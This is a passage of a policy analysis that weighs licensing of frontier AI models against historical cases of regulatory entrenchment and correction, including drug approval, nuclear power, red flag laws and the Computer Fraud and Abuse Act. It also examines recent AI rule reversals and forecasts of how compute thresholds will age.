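| Before training | A company planning a run above a large compute threshold applies for permission. It describes the model, gives a timetable, predicts the model's capabilities and proves that its security measures are in place. | Companies that have paid for the security measures, which a newcomer must buy before it has anything to sell |
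| During training | The regulator monitors the run and lists the requirements for release. The company plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. | The earliest applicants, if the regulator adopts their methods as the standard |
| After training | The company carries out the experiments, and the regulator checks the results. | Reviewers and testing firms |
| Decision | If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card with conditions for its use. Otherwise the company may not release it. | Officials who would be blamed for a bad approval |
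| After release | The company maintains safeguards, and the regulator can order a recall. | Licence holders whose competitors are still waiting |

Veto points and foreign copies matter only later, when somebody proposes to abolish the whole procedure.

Individual approvals can also become hard to undo. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the US Constitution's guarantee of fair procedure would require the government to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. Once a developer has such an interest, officials would have to follow a fair process before taking it away. Reversing a mistaken approval would therefore take longer, but Congress could still repeal the licensing law.

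### Objections to licensing

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) doubt that a regulator could write the list of requirements. A crash test works because engineers know roughly how people crash cars. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, and many of its uses are unknown when the developer finishes it. Developers also update models often, so the regulator would have to decide which updates need a new licence. A strict rule would make developers reapply often, while a lax one would let a model change substantially after approval.

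Two problems could make a mistaken licensing rule last longer. If nobody can say what a safe model is, it is hard to show that a requirement is unnecessary, and a cautious official has no reason to drop it. Guha and colleagues also expect more models to qualify for licensing as methods improve, so applicants would wait longer and the authority would need more staff.

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that a malicious developer can ignore a licensing requirement, so the government would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. That gets harder as training gets cheaper. They report that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, and they estimate that Falcon, then one of the best openly available language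 models, cost less than $1 million to train. Their own figures of 384 chips running for 60 days, at $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, give between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so the estimate holds only near the bottom of the price range. They think licensing would delay the risks by a few years at most.

They also argue that licensing would concentrate the industry. If thousands of applications run on one company's model, a single security flaw affects all of them, and a job applicant whom the model rejects once may be rejected everywhere. They describe the companies' lobbying for licences as regulatory capture.

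The claims that a licence protects incumbents and that it is easy to evade are in some tension, because a licence that anyone can evade offers incumbents little protection from competition. Both can be true if law-abiding start-ups stay out of the market while criminals and foreign developers carry on. That would be the worst outcome, since the licence would then stop mainly the people least likely to cause harm. How likely it is depends on the cost of training. *Certified Safe* put that cost at more than $100 million for the most capable models of 2024. Few criminals could pay that, but they could wait for the price of the same capability to fall.

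Capture is harder to prove, since a company that sincerely feared its own technology would also ask for regulation. Company employees helped write Anderljung and colleagues' paper, but it warns about incumbents' power. A company's conduct after it receives a licence is stronger evidence than its statements when asking for one, but only industries with a long history of licensing can provide that evidence.

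### Drug approval since 1938

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. It contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. If the FDA did not object within a set period, the company could sell the drug. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in Europe, Congress removed that time limit and required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, although the FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law.

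Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated what the 1962 law had cost. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with an active compound not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, Peltzman fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year. Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall of about 25 a year to the law. After subtracting the money that patients saved by not buying useless drugs, he estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on all drug purchases.

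*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, objects that this method counts everything else that changed after 1962 as an effect of regulation. Researchers may have used up the easiest discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and manufacturers, who might have become more careful under any law. Better toxicology had also made testing more expensive, and companies had their own reasons to do that testing. An FDA commissioner pointed out that new drugs had become rarer in England, France and Germany too.

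Peltzman had anticipated part of this objection. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, so the relative decline probably had a cause specific to the United States. He added that the comparison might understate the effect, because British companies also sold in America and might abandon a drug that couldn't justify the cost of American approval. Grabowski and colleagues side with him against the FDA's claim that only worthless drugs had disappeared. The experts whose ratings Peltzman collected classed fewer than 10 percent of new drugs as ineffective both before and after 1962. His figure is still best read as an upper estimate of the losses from fewer useful drugs, and his article leaves out any gain in safety.

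The study measures the cost of a broad rule, not whether the rule became entrenched. Grabowski and colleagues provide more relevant evidence on entrenchment, reporting that drugs introduced in the previous five years fell from 20 percent of prescription drug sales in 1961 to 5.5 percent in 1971. Makers of established drugs therefore faced much less new competition, as the theory of protected incumbents predicts, but this doesn't show that they lobbied to keep the law. A 1977 essay in the magazine *Regulation*, whose archive the Cato Institute now hosts, gives evidence of how policymakers received criticism of the rule. It reviews studies of whether the FDA approved drugs too readily or rejected too many, and describes their "exceedingly chilly reception by the policy community."

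Drug approval became faster once the people harmed by delay could identify themselves. In 1988, AIDS patients and their supporters protested at the FDA's headquarters for access to experimental drugs, and the agency created quicker routes to approval. From 1992, drug companies paid fees to fund more reviewers. Guha and colleagues report that the median review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, compared with 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018, though the FDA may have saved some of that time by accepting weaker evidence.

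Congress has nevertheless kept the basic approval requirement for drugs for more than 60 years. That alone doesn't prove entrenchment, because a useful rule would also survive. *Certified Safe* treats the FDA as one of the most successful regulators in the world, and many patients would presumably agree. The drug record suggests only that an approval requirement can last despite serious evidence of its drawbacks, while officials change how they apply it.

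Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell considered how well FDA-style approval would transfer to AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results. They think it fits frontier AI poorly in several ways. The product is hard to define when developers keep changing it and other companies build on it. Nobody can assign sensible probabilities to some of the harms, whereas a drug trial can at least count how many patients recover. A harm may also spread far beyond the person who uses the model. Carpenter and Ezell don't permanently rule out approval regulation, but suggest that regulators first learn from lighter forms of AI regulation and from better tests.

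### Nuclear power and the other causes of rising cost

People who warn about licensing usually cite nuclear power. Winter and Bullock write that overregulation arguably deprived society of cheap, clean energy, and that air pollution from other energy sources probably killed hundreds of thousands of people as a result. Judging this claim requires separating the effects of licensing from the other reasons American reactors became so expensive.

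Licensing certainly contributed to the US nuclear industry's problems. Until 1989 a utility needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it, so it could spend billions before learning whether it could sell any power. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially, because the county refused to help plan an evacuation. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also ordered changes to plants already under construction, so utilities had to redo finished work.

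But in the same years interest rates rose steeply and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, which made long projects more expensive to finance and less necessary. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, broke down American construction costs by component. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering and supervising workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of it. Some indirect expenses also come from regulation, since a rule that changes halfway through construction creates more work for engineers and supervisors.

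*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) collects costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose rapidly in the United States, rose much less in several other countries, and fell in South Korea. All seven countries license reactors, so a licence requirement cannot by itself explain the American increase. The way American regulators applied the requirement might explain it, along with the variety of American designs and the number of utilities building them.

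Two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia were built under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's newer combined licence, issued in 2012, which settled most questions before construction. They still entered service about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost more than $30 billion against an early estimate of about $14 billion. Incomplete designs, an inexperienced supply chain and the bankruptcy of the main contractor, Westinghouse, account for much of the overrun.

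Reform of nuclear licensing has been slow but substantial, though companies still need a licence. The commission introduced the combined licence 35 years after a 1954 law opened the industry to private companies. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2, lowered fees for applicants with advanced reactors and required the commission to consider the benefits of nuclear power in its mission. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application and to rewrite its regulations.

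The nuclear industry campaigned for faster licensing, which doesn't fit the view that incumbents defend barriers to entry. It probably did so because reactor makers earn money by building new reactors, so delays hurt them as much as newcomers. Frontier AI developers are in a similar position, since each would have to license its next model as well as its current one. An incumbent might therefore defend the licence requirement but press for quick approval of its own applications.

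### Do crisis laws stick or erode?

Financial lawyers disagree about whether rules passed in a crisis last too long or too briefly. Roberta Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012), argues that Congress passes major financial laws after a crash, when it knows little about what went wrong and adopts ready-made proposals. Such laws will contain errors, and the veto points in American government make them very hard to revise. She therefore wants crisis laws to expire unless Congress renews them.

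John Coffee replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that the real danger is that reforms will be weakened rather than entrenched. Investors are scattered and rarely organize, so only a crisis gives reformers enough public support to defeat the banks. When public attention fades, the industry keeps lobbying. Coffee describes a "regulatory sine curve", in which enforcement rises after a crash and falls as the market recovers. On this view, an expiry date would help the industry, which would only need to prevent renewal.

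The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, partly supports each of them. It made public companies pay an outside auditor to check their internal financial controls. Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies in 2010, and in 2012 it gave many newly listed ones up to five years' relief. Large companies have had to pay for the audits throughout. After the 2008 crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act placed stricter supervision on banks with more than $50 billion in assets, and in 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. In both cases Congress kept the law but applied it to fewer companies, much as the senators in the invented example cut the burden from 7 to 5.

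Coffee's account depends on the industry wanting the rule gone. AI developers have the money and organization to fight a licence they dislike. But if the largest come to value it as a barrier to entry, they may lobby to weaken the safety tests and keep the licence. The licence would then persist, as Romano predicts, while the tests weakened, as Coffee predicts. The public would get less protection than the original law was meant to provide and would still have less competition.

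### How often Congress changes its laws

Case studies tend to feature laws that survived long enough to become notorious, so statistical studies of many laws are a useful check. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed every federal domestic spending programme created between 1971 and 2003 and recorded whether Congress ended it, restructured it or changed its budget. They distinguished programmes that ended from those that continued in another form. Endings and restructurings were common, and were most likely when the party make-up of Congress differed greatly from that of the Congress that created the programme.

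In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) used event-history analysis to study how long major federal laws lasted before Congress amended them. This method estimates the chance that a law still unchanged at the start of a year will be changed during it. Laws passed when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency were more likely to be amended later, perhaps because they contain compromises that neither party likes. Jordan Ragusa (2010) applied the same method to repeals in *The Lifecycle of Public Policy*, which covers landmark laws from 1951 to 2006. In a later study of repeals from 1877 to 2012, he and Nathaniel Birkhead found that repeals were most likely when a united party had just regained control of Congress after a long time in the minority.

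These yearly chances correspond to B in the worked model, the time needed to cut back a rule already known to be wrong. If Congress has a 10 percent chance of correcting the rule each year, the average wait is ten years, as in the base case. If the chance is 30 percent after a change of party control and 3 percent otherwise, the wait depends mostly on elections. A frontier AI law passed with bipartisan support might then take longer to correct than one passed by a single party, because a change of control would bring in fewer opponents of the law.

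These results may not apply directly to AI licences. A spending programme needs money from Congress every year, so opponents can cut its funding without repealing it, whereas a ban on unlicensed models stays in force even if the licensing office loses its budget. Cutting that budget would make the rule harsher, since applicants would wait longer for permission. Studies of amendment also include changes that tighten a law as well as those that loosen it. In 1962, for example, Congress amended the 1938 drug law to make approval harder to get.

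## How quickly have over-broad technology rules been corrected?

In the worked model, lawmakers needed ten years to cut back a rule that they already knew was too broad. The first AI rules to run into problems changed much faster. Between January 2025 and July 2026, American and European authorities revoked, suspended, postponed or replaced four of them, each within about two years of adopting it. Older technology laws took between two years and three decades to change.

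Only two of the four AI rules dealt with frontier models or the chips needed to train them. The other two, the EU's duties on high-risk AI systems and Colorado's 2024 AI Act, apply more to uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, than to frontier models. They are evidence of how legislatures revise AI laws in general, but a frontier law might fare differently.

### Revocation by the executive

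Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, contained the first American reporting rule for frontier models. Developers had to tell the federal government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, how they were protecting its weights, and how it had performed in safety tests. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, together with dozens of Biden's other orders.

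It is hard to show that this rule was too broad, because it was revoked before much evidence could accumulate. Maldonado points out that no model on the market had crossed the threshold when Biden set it, and that the first to do so was Grok 3, in February 2025, a month after the revocation. ESM3, a protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024, did exceed the order's lower threshold for biological models. It took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times that threshold. If ESM3 was harmless, the order made the company file an unnecessary report, which is a small burden.

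The AI Diffusion Rule was more plausibly too broad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, released it on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office. The rule extended licensing of advanced AI chips to the whole world, sorted countries into three tiers with different limits, and restricted exports of the weights of some advanced models. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, critics argued that it would push foreign buyers toward other suppliers. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

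Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* warned that, despite that announcement, the provisions would stay in the export regulations until BIS published a formal notice. That took another eighteen months. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) dates the formal rescission to November 19, 2026. Until then, exporters had to rely on a promise of non-enforcement that BIS could have withdrawn with another announcement.

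BIS rescinded the old rule in the same document that created new licence requirements. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. BIS also added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the roughly 40 countries to which chip exports already required a licence. The title of Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) suggests that export lawyers found the new requirements familiar.

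The Diffusion Rule was dropped quickly, but licensing continued and has since expanded. The new controls are narrower than the Diffusion Rule because they omit its worldwide requirement for chips and its control on model weights, but they are broader than those BIS was enforcing in mid-2025. The administration had also drafted a rule requiring US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, which it withdrew in March 2026. Business Standard's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* reports that the Commerce Department had just called Biden's version "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous."

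### Postponement in the European Union

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. The Act's heaviest duties on AI systems apply to those it classifies as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers, and AI that performs safety functions in certain products. Companies selling these systems must manage the systems' risks, document how they work and make human oversight possible. The duties for uses such as hiring were due to start on August 2, 2026, and those for products a year later.

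By late 2025, the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were behind schedule, and so were many of the national authorities that would supervise those companies. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to the law on November 19, 2025. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the two start dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied.

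Most of this correction changed the rules' timing rather than their breadth. In the preamble, the legislators blamed missing standards and authorities for a compliance burden that was "heavier than expected", and insisted they were not lowering the level of protection. This made agreement easier, because supporters of the duties could still accept that companies shouldn't have to meet them without instructions.

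The legislators did admit that one part of the Act was too broad. They wrote that its definition of a "safety component" risked extending the high-risk category "beyond what is justified by the risk-based approach of that Regulation." Under the new definition, a component has a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce a danger, so a feature meant only to add convenience or improve performance doesn't qualify. The change is modest because a component whose failure would endanger people still counts as a safety component, whatever its maker intended. The amending regulation also weakened a duty to train staff in the use of AI and moved machinery to its own sectoral rules.

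The same regulation also corrected a place where the original Act was too narrow. The Act did not explicitly ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child abuse, so legislators added a ban.

Postponement creates its own problems. Companies could not safely stop preparing for August 2026 until the amendment became law, so the most diligent of them wasted the most effort. Lawmakers will have no more experience of the high-risk duties in December 2027 than they had in 2026, because nobody will have had to meet them. The later date also exempts more systems, because a company that puts the first unit of a system on the market before the duties start can generally keep selling it without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change.

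None of this delayed the Act's separate duties on general-purpose models, which are the EU's actual frontier rules. The Omnibus is therefore little evidence of how easily the EU could cut those duties back.

### Replacement in Colorado and Nevada

Colorado's legislators postponed their AI law and then replaced it. Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act on May 17, 2024, despite what he called "reservations", according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The Act covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or medical care. It required developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and required users to assess each system's effects every year.

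The Act was due to start in February 2026. In 2025 the legislature failed to agree on amendments and instead moved the date to June 30, 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026, while a lawsuit continued. Polis signed a replacement on May 14, less than seven weeks before the original would have taken effect.

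The replacement reduced the law's burden much more than its coverage. It dropped the duty of care and the yearly assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains, but still requires companies to disclose information and keep records. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) still applies to decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. From January 1, 2027, a company must tell people when it uses AI to influence such a decision. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the AI's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, let them ask a human to reconsider.

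Polis had doubts about the 2024 Act on the day he signed it, so nearly all of the two years before it was replaced were spent changing a law that its critics already thought mistaken. That period corresponds to B in the worked model. The loss during it was probably small for a law of this kind, because companies had to prepare for the duties but never had to carry them out.

Nevada made a clearer drafting mistake in June 2011, when it passed Assembly Bill 511, the first American law on driverless cars. The law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself "without the active intervention of a human operator." It defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to make a machine duplicate or mimic human behaviour. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that commentators soon noticed that these definitions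 covered automatic collision avoidance and other features of ordinary new cars. Read literally, the law applied rules meant for driverless cars to many new models.

Nevada's legislature adopted a more detailed definition in 2013, two years after the original. It holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so this was its first regular opportunity to correct an obvious mistake. Regulations from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which took effect in March 2012, had already excluded features such as crash avoidance, parking assistance and adaptive cruise control, so the legislature was partly correcting a mistake that officials had already contained.

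### The red flag laws

Critics of early AI regulation often point to old road laws. *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cites Britain's Locomotives Act 1865. The Act required somebody to walk at least 60 yards ahead of a self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag to warn people with horses, so the vehicle could go no faster than a pedestrian. Parliament ended the restriction for cars in 1896, after 31 years. Vermont, whose legislature met every other year, passed a similar law in 1894 and repealed it two years later. Few motor vehicles were on its roads, so the mistake probably did very little harm.

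The 31-year figure overstates how long Parliament took to correct a known error. In 1865 the vehicles were mostly traction engines, heavy steam machines that damaged roads and frightened horses, so sending someone ahead was a defensible precaution. Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878 but still required a person to walk ahead. Petrol cars reached British roads only in the mid-1890s, and Parliament exempted them from the escort requirement within about two years.

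The law may, however, have helped to keep faster vehicles off the road until then, since inventors had little reason to develop a fast steam carriage that would have to follow a pedestrian. If so, the rule prevented the evidence that it was too broad from emerging, and a ban on large training runs might do the same.

The AEI article adds that the law caused accidents after its repeal, because people who had seen only slow vehicles didn't get out of the way of fast ones. It gives no accident figures, and pedestrians would have had to get used to cars whenever they arrived. The lost decades of faster transport are a more plausible harm, but nobody can say how many of those decades were lost because of the law.

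### Narrowing by the courts

American courts took 25 years to settle the main problem with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed the Act in 1984 and introduced the current wording of its central provision in 1996. The provision covers anyone who obtains information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding "authorized access". Under the broadest reading, an employee who reads social media at work against company policy could be committing a crime. Prosecutors brought cases against people who had broken a website's terms of service or used an employer's network for personal reasons.

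In 2012 the federal appeals court for California and other western states rejected the broad reading, warning that "ubiquitous, seldom-prosecuted crimes invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement." Courts in some other regions kept it, so for nine more years the same conduct could be a federal crime in one state and legal in another. The Supreme Court resolved most of the disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. The defendant, a Georgia police officer, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Court held that using permitted access for a bad purpose does not violate the Act.

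In 2013, after the programmer Aaron Swartz killed himself while facing charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to narrow the law, but neither chamber passed it.

Courts are slow partly because they have to wait for a suitable case. A prosecutor has to charge someone, the defendant has to appeal instead of accepting a plea bargain, and the Supreme Court usually intervenes only after lower courts have disagreed. Judges are also limited by the law's wording. They can interpret an ambiguous phrase such as "without authorization", but they can't raise a compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27. If the threshold is too low, a legislature or an agency has to change it, as American officials repeatedly did with export limits on supercomputers.

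### Corrected errors or changes of power?

A quick reversal shows that someone had the power to reverse a rule, but not that the rule was wrong. On January 20, 2025, Trump could have revoked a well-drafted reporting rule as easily as a bad one, and the next president can do the same to whatever he puts in its place. State laws such as California's SB 53 are less exposed to this because a president can't revoke them by signing an order.

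The worked model assumed that lawmakers would cut back a broad rule only if it turned out to be unnecessary. When correction took two years, a broad rule was the better choice if the irreversible loss D exceeded 80. Now suppose there is also a 50 percent chance that a new government revokes a necessary broad rule, and that society then suffers the same loss as under a narrow rule. This adds 0.2 × 0.5 × (80 + D), or 8 + 0.1D, to the broad rule's expected loss and raises the break-even D from 80 to 240. That is still below the break-even of 400 for a ten-year wait for repeal, but easy revocation loses much of its advantage if governments revoke necessary rules along with unnecessary ones.

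When the people who adopted a rule later support changing it, that is a better sign that lawmakers have corrected an error. In Colorado, Polis signed both laws and state senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both. Nevada also had the same governor throughout. In the EU, Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission when it proposed both the AI Act and the delay, although the 2024 elections had moved the European Parliament to the right in between.

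Both American executive reversals followed a change of president. On chip exports, Trump's officials eventually adopted a narrower version of some of the same controls, which suggests that they accepted part of Biden's purpose but objected to how far his rule went. Executive Order 14110 is the weakest evidence of correction among the four AI cases, because it was only slightly too broad and Trump cancelled it along with many of Biden's other orders.

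Even lawmakers who change their own rule may be responding to pressure rather than evidence. Colorado's legislators faced a lawsuit and heavy industry criticism, and because the 2024 Act never took effect, no one had experience showing that its duties were excessive. Calling the change a correction assumes that the duty of care was a mistake. Someone who considers automated discrimination a serious danger could reasonably see the same vote as a loss of protection.

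### Rules missing from the list

These eight cases can't show how long an over-broad rule usually lasts, because the list includes only rules that were later changed. Suppose a legislature passes ten over-broad laws, fixes four of them after two years and never changes the other six. A researcher who collects the known corrections will report an average of two years, even though most of the over-broad laws are still in force.

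A provision of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans the distribution of technology designed mainly to break the encryption on copyrighted works. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, one of the provision's drafters said that Congress had aimed it at "black boxes", physical devices for piracy. Pirates used free software instead, and courts applied the ban to computer code and even to links to websites that hosted it, despite free-speech objections. The provision is still law after 28 years. Some people welcome its wider reach, but by the drafter's account of its purpose it was too broad, and a list of corrected laws would leave it out.

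The dates also bias the comparison between AI rules and older ones. The four AI rules all date from October 2023 or later, so by December 2026 none of them could have taken much more than three years to correct. Other AI rules from the same period may take twenty years, but nobody can know that yet. The bias runs the other way for older laws, since people remember the British red flag requirement and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act partly because they lasted so long. A fairer study would start with every technology rule adopted in a given period, judge the breadth of each without knowing its later history, and record how long each lasted, including those that never changed.

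The AI cases are also limited because the rules were too new for the main causes of entrenchment to develop. Authorities suspended the Diffusion Rule, postponed the EU duties and replaced the Colorado Act before companies had to comply with the parts at issue, while Executive Order 14110 required only reports. No company had held a valuable licence for years, and no agency had built a large staff around the rule. The cases are therefore good evidence that governments can change a new AI rule, but they provide very little evidence about a frontier licence that has operated for a decade.

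The times in the table run from a rule's adoption to its correction, so they include the period before anyone recognized the error. The worked model counts that period separately from B.

| Rule | Adopted | Corrected | Route | Time taken | Main cost in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, reporting rule | October 30, 2023 | January 20, 2025 | Presidential revocation | 15 months | Reports from a few developers |
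| AI Diffusion Rule | January 13, 2025 | Suspended May 13, 2025; rescinded November 19, 2026 | Agency decision | 4 months to suspension, 22 to rescission | Preparation, then legal uncertainty |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | June 13, 2024 | July 27, 2026 | Postponement, with some narrowing | 25 months | Preparation for the original date |
| Colorado AI Act | May 17, 2024 | May 14, 2026 | Postponement, then replacement | 24 months | Preparation and a lawsuit |
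| Nevada AB 511 | June 2011 | March 2012 by regulation; 2013 by statute | Agency regulation, then replacement | 9 months by regulation, about 2 years by statute | Uncertainty for carmakers |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 1996 wording | 1996 | 2012 in western states; 2021 nationally | Court rulings | 16 years in western states, 25 nationally | Prosecutions for minor conduct |
| British red flag law | 1865 | 1896 | Legislative repeal for cars | 31 years | Slower road transport, never measured |
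| Vermont red flag law | 1894 | 1896 | Legislative repeal | 2 years | Probably very little |

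## What happens to a compute threshold as technology changes?

Lawmakers and courts corrected most of these older rules once or twice. A compute threshold may need correcting every few years, because its effect changes even when nobody amends the text. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* argues that a compute threshold that fits its purpose at first will soon be both too broad and too narrow. Developers can afford more computing every year, so ordinary models start to exceed the threshold. Better training methods also let developers reach a given capability with less computing, so a model as dangerous as the ones lawmakers had in mind can stay below it.

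### How fast a fixed number goes out of date

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 training operations today, and better methods cut that requirement by two-thirds each year. After three years it would take 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24. A model with the capability could then fall below both the American threshold of 10^26 and the European threshold of 10^25.

Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress vary widely, and threefold is within their range. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports existing estimates from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. The table applies the lowest and highest to the same example.

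| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After three years | After five years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 2.1 years |
| 5.3 times | 1.9 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 1.4 years |

A single yearly rate may be misleading. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested some improvements on small models and found others in earlier studies. Together, these explained less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, compared with a previous estimate of 22,000-fold. They attribute most of the difference to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which saves more compute in larger training runs. If they are right, small developers benefit less than the table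 implies and will take longer to reach dangerous capabilities.

One pair of models roughly fits the threefold rate. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later by the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens using 37 billion parameters at a time, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. It beat the original GPT-4 on most common tests with less than a sixth of the compute, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. But this is only one pair, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs. If it did, some of the saving depended on OpenAI's own spending.

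A legislature would have to divide its threshold by three every year to keep covering the same capability. To keep covering only models near the cutting edge, it would have to multiply the threshold by about five every year, since Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown at that rate since 2020. If both trends continued for three years, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 3.7 × 10^24 under the first policy and rise to 1.25 × 10^28 under the second, more than 3,000 times as high. The two meanings of "frontier AI" that Toner and Fist distinguished require opposite changes, so an agency with the power to update a threshold needs to know which purpose it is serving.

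### Forecasts of how many models will cross the line

Epoch AI forecasts the number of "notable" models, meaning those that are state of the art, highly cited, expensive, widely used or historically important. It first estimates the largest training run in each future year from investment in chips, computing power per dollar, and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models will be spread out below the largest one much as they were between 2010 and 2024, adjusts for how many cluster near the top, and draws samples to count how many exceed each threshold.

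In the median scenario, Epoch AI expects 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. If investment stalls once the data centres already under construction are finished, the 2030 figure falls to 61. If investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and pay for a trillion-dollar cluster of chips, the figure rises to 528.

Another 2025 forecast, based on Epoch's data up to 2023, gives 90 percent ranges of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. Under the same forecast, a moving threshold, set at one tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year.

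The counts so far are too incomplete to test these forecasts. Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10^25, in a list that ends in mid-2025. That number would have to grow 38 to 89 percent a year to reach the forecast range by the end of 2028, which is plausible given that it grew from one to 33 in little more than two years. Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch calls the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative. In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26, although the model had been released a year earlier. Growth may have slowed, or developers may have stopped publishing the details that outsiders need to estimate training compute.

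The forecasts also count fewer models than a regulator would if the law treated each released version as a separate model. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3, as one model because they share a single large training run.

In Epoch's median scenario, training compute grows more from higher spending than from cheaper chips. Investment in the largest run triples every year, while computing per dollar improves by a factor of only 1.3. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations that costs $100 million today would still cost about $46 million in three years. Most developers above the threshold in 2030 will therefore still be well-funded organizations, though many of their models will be far behind the leading models.

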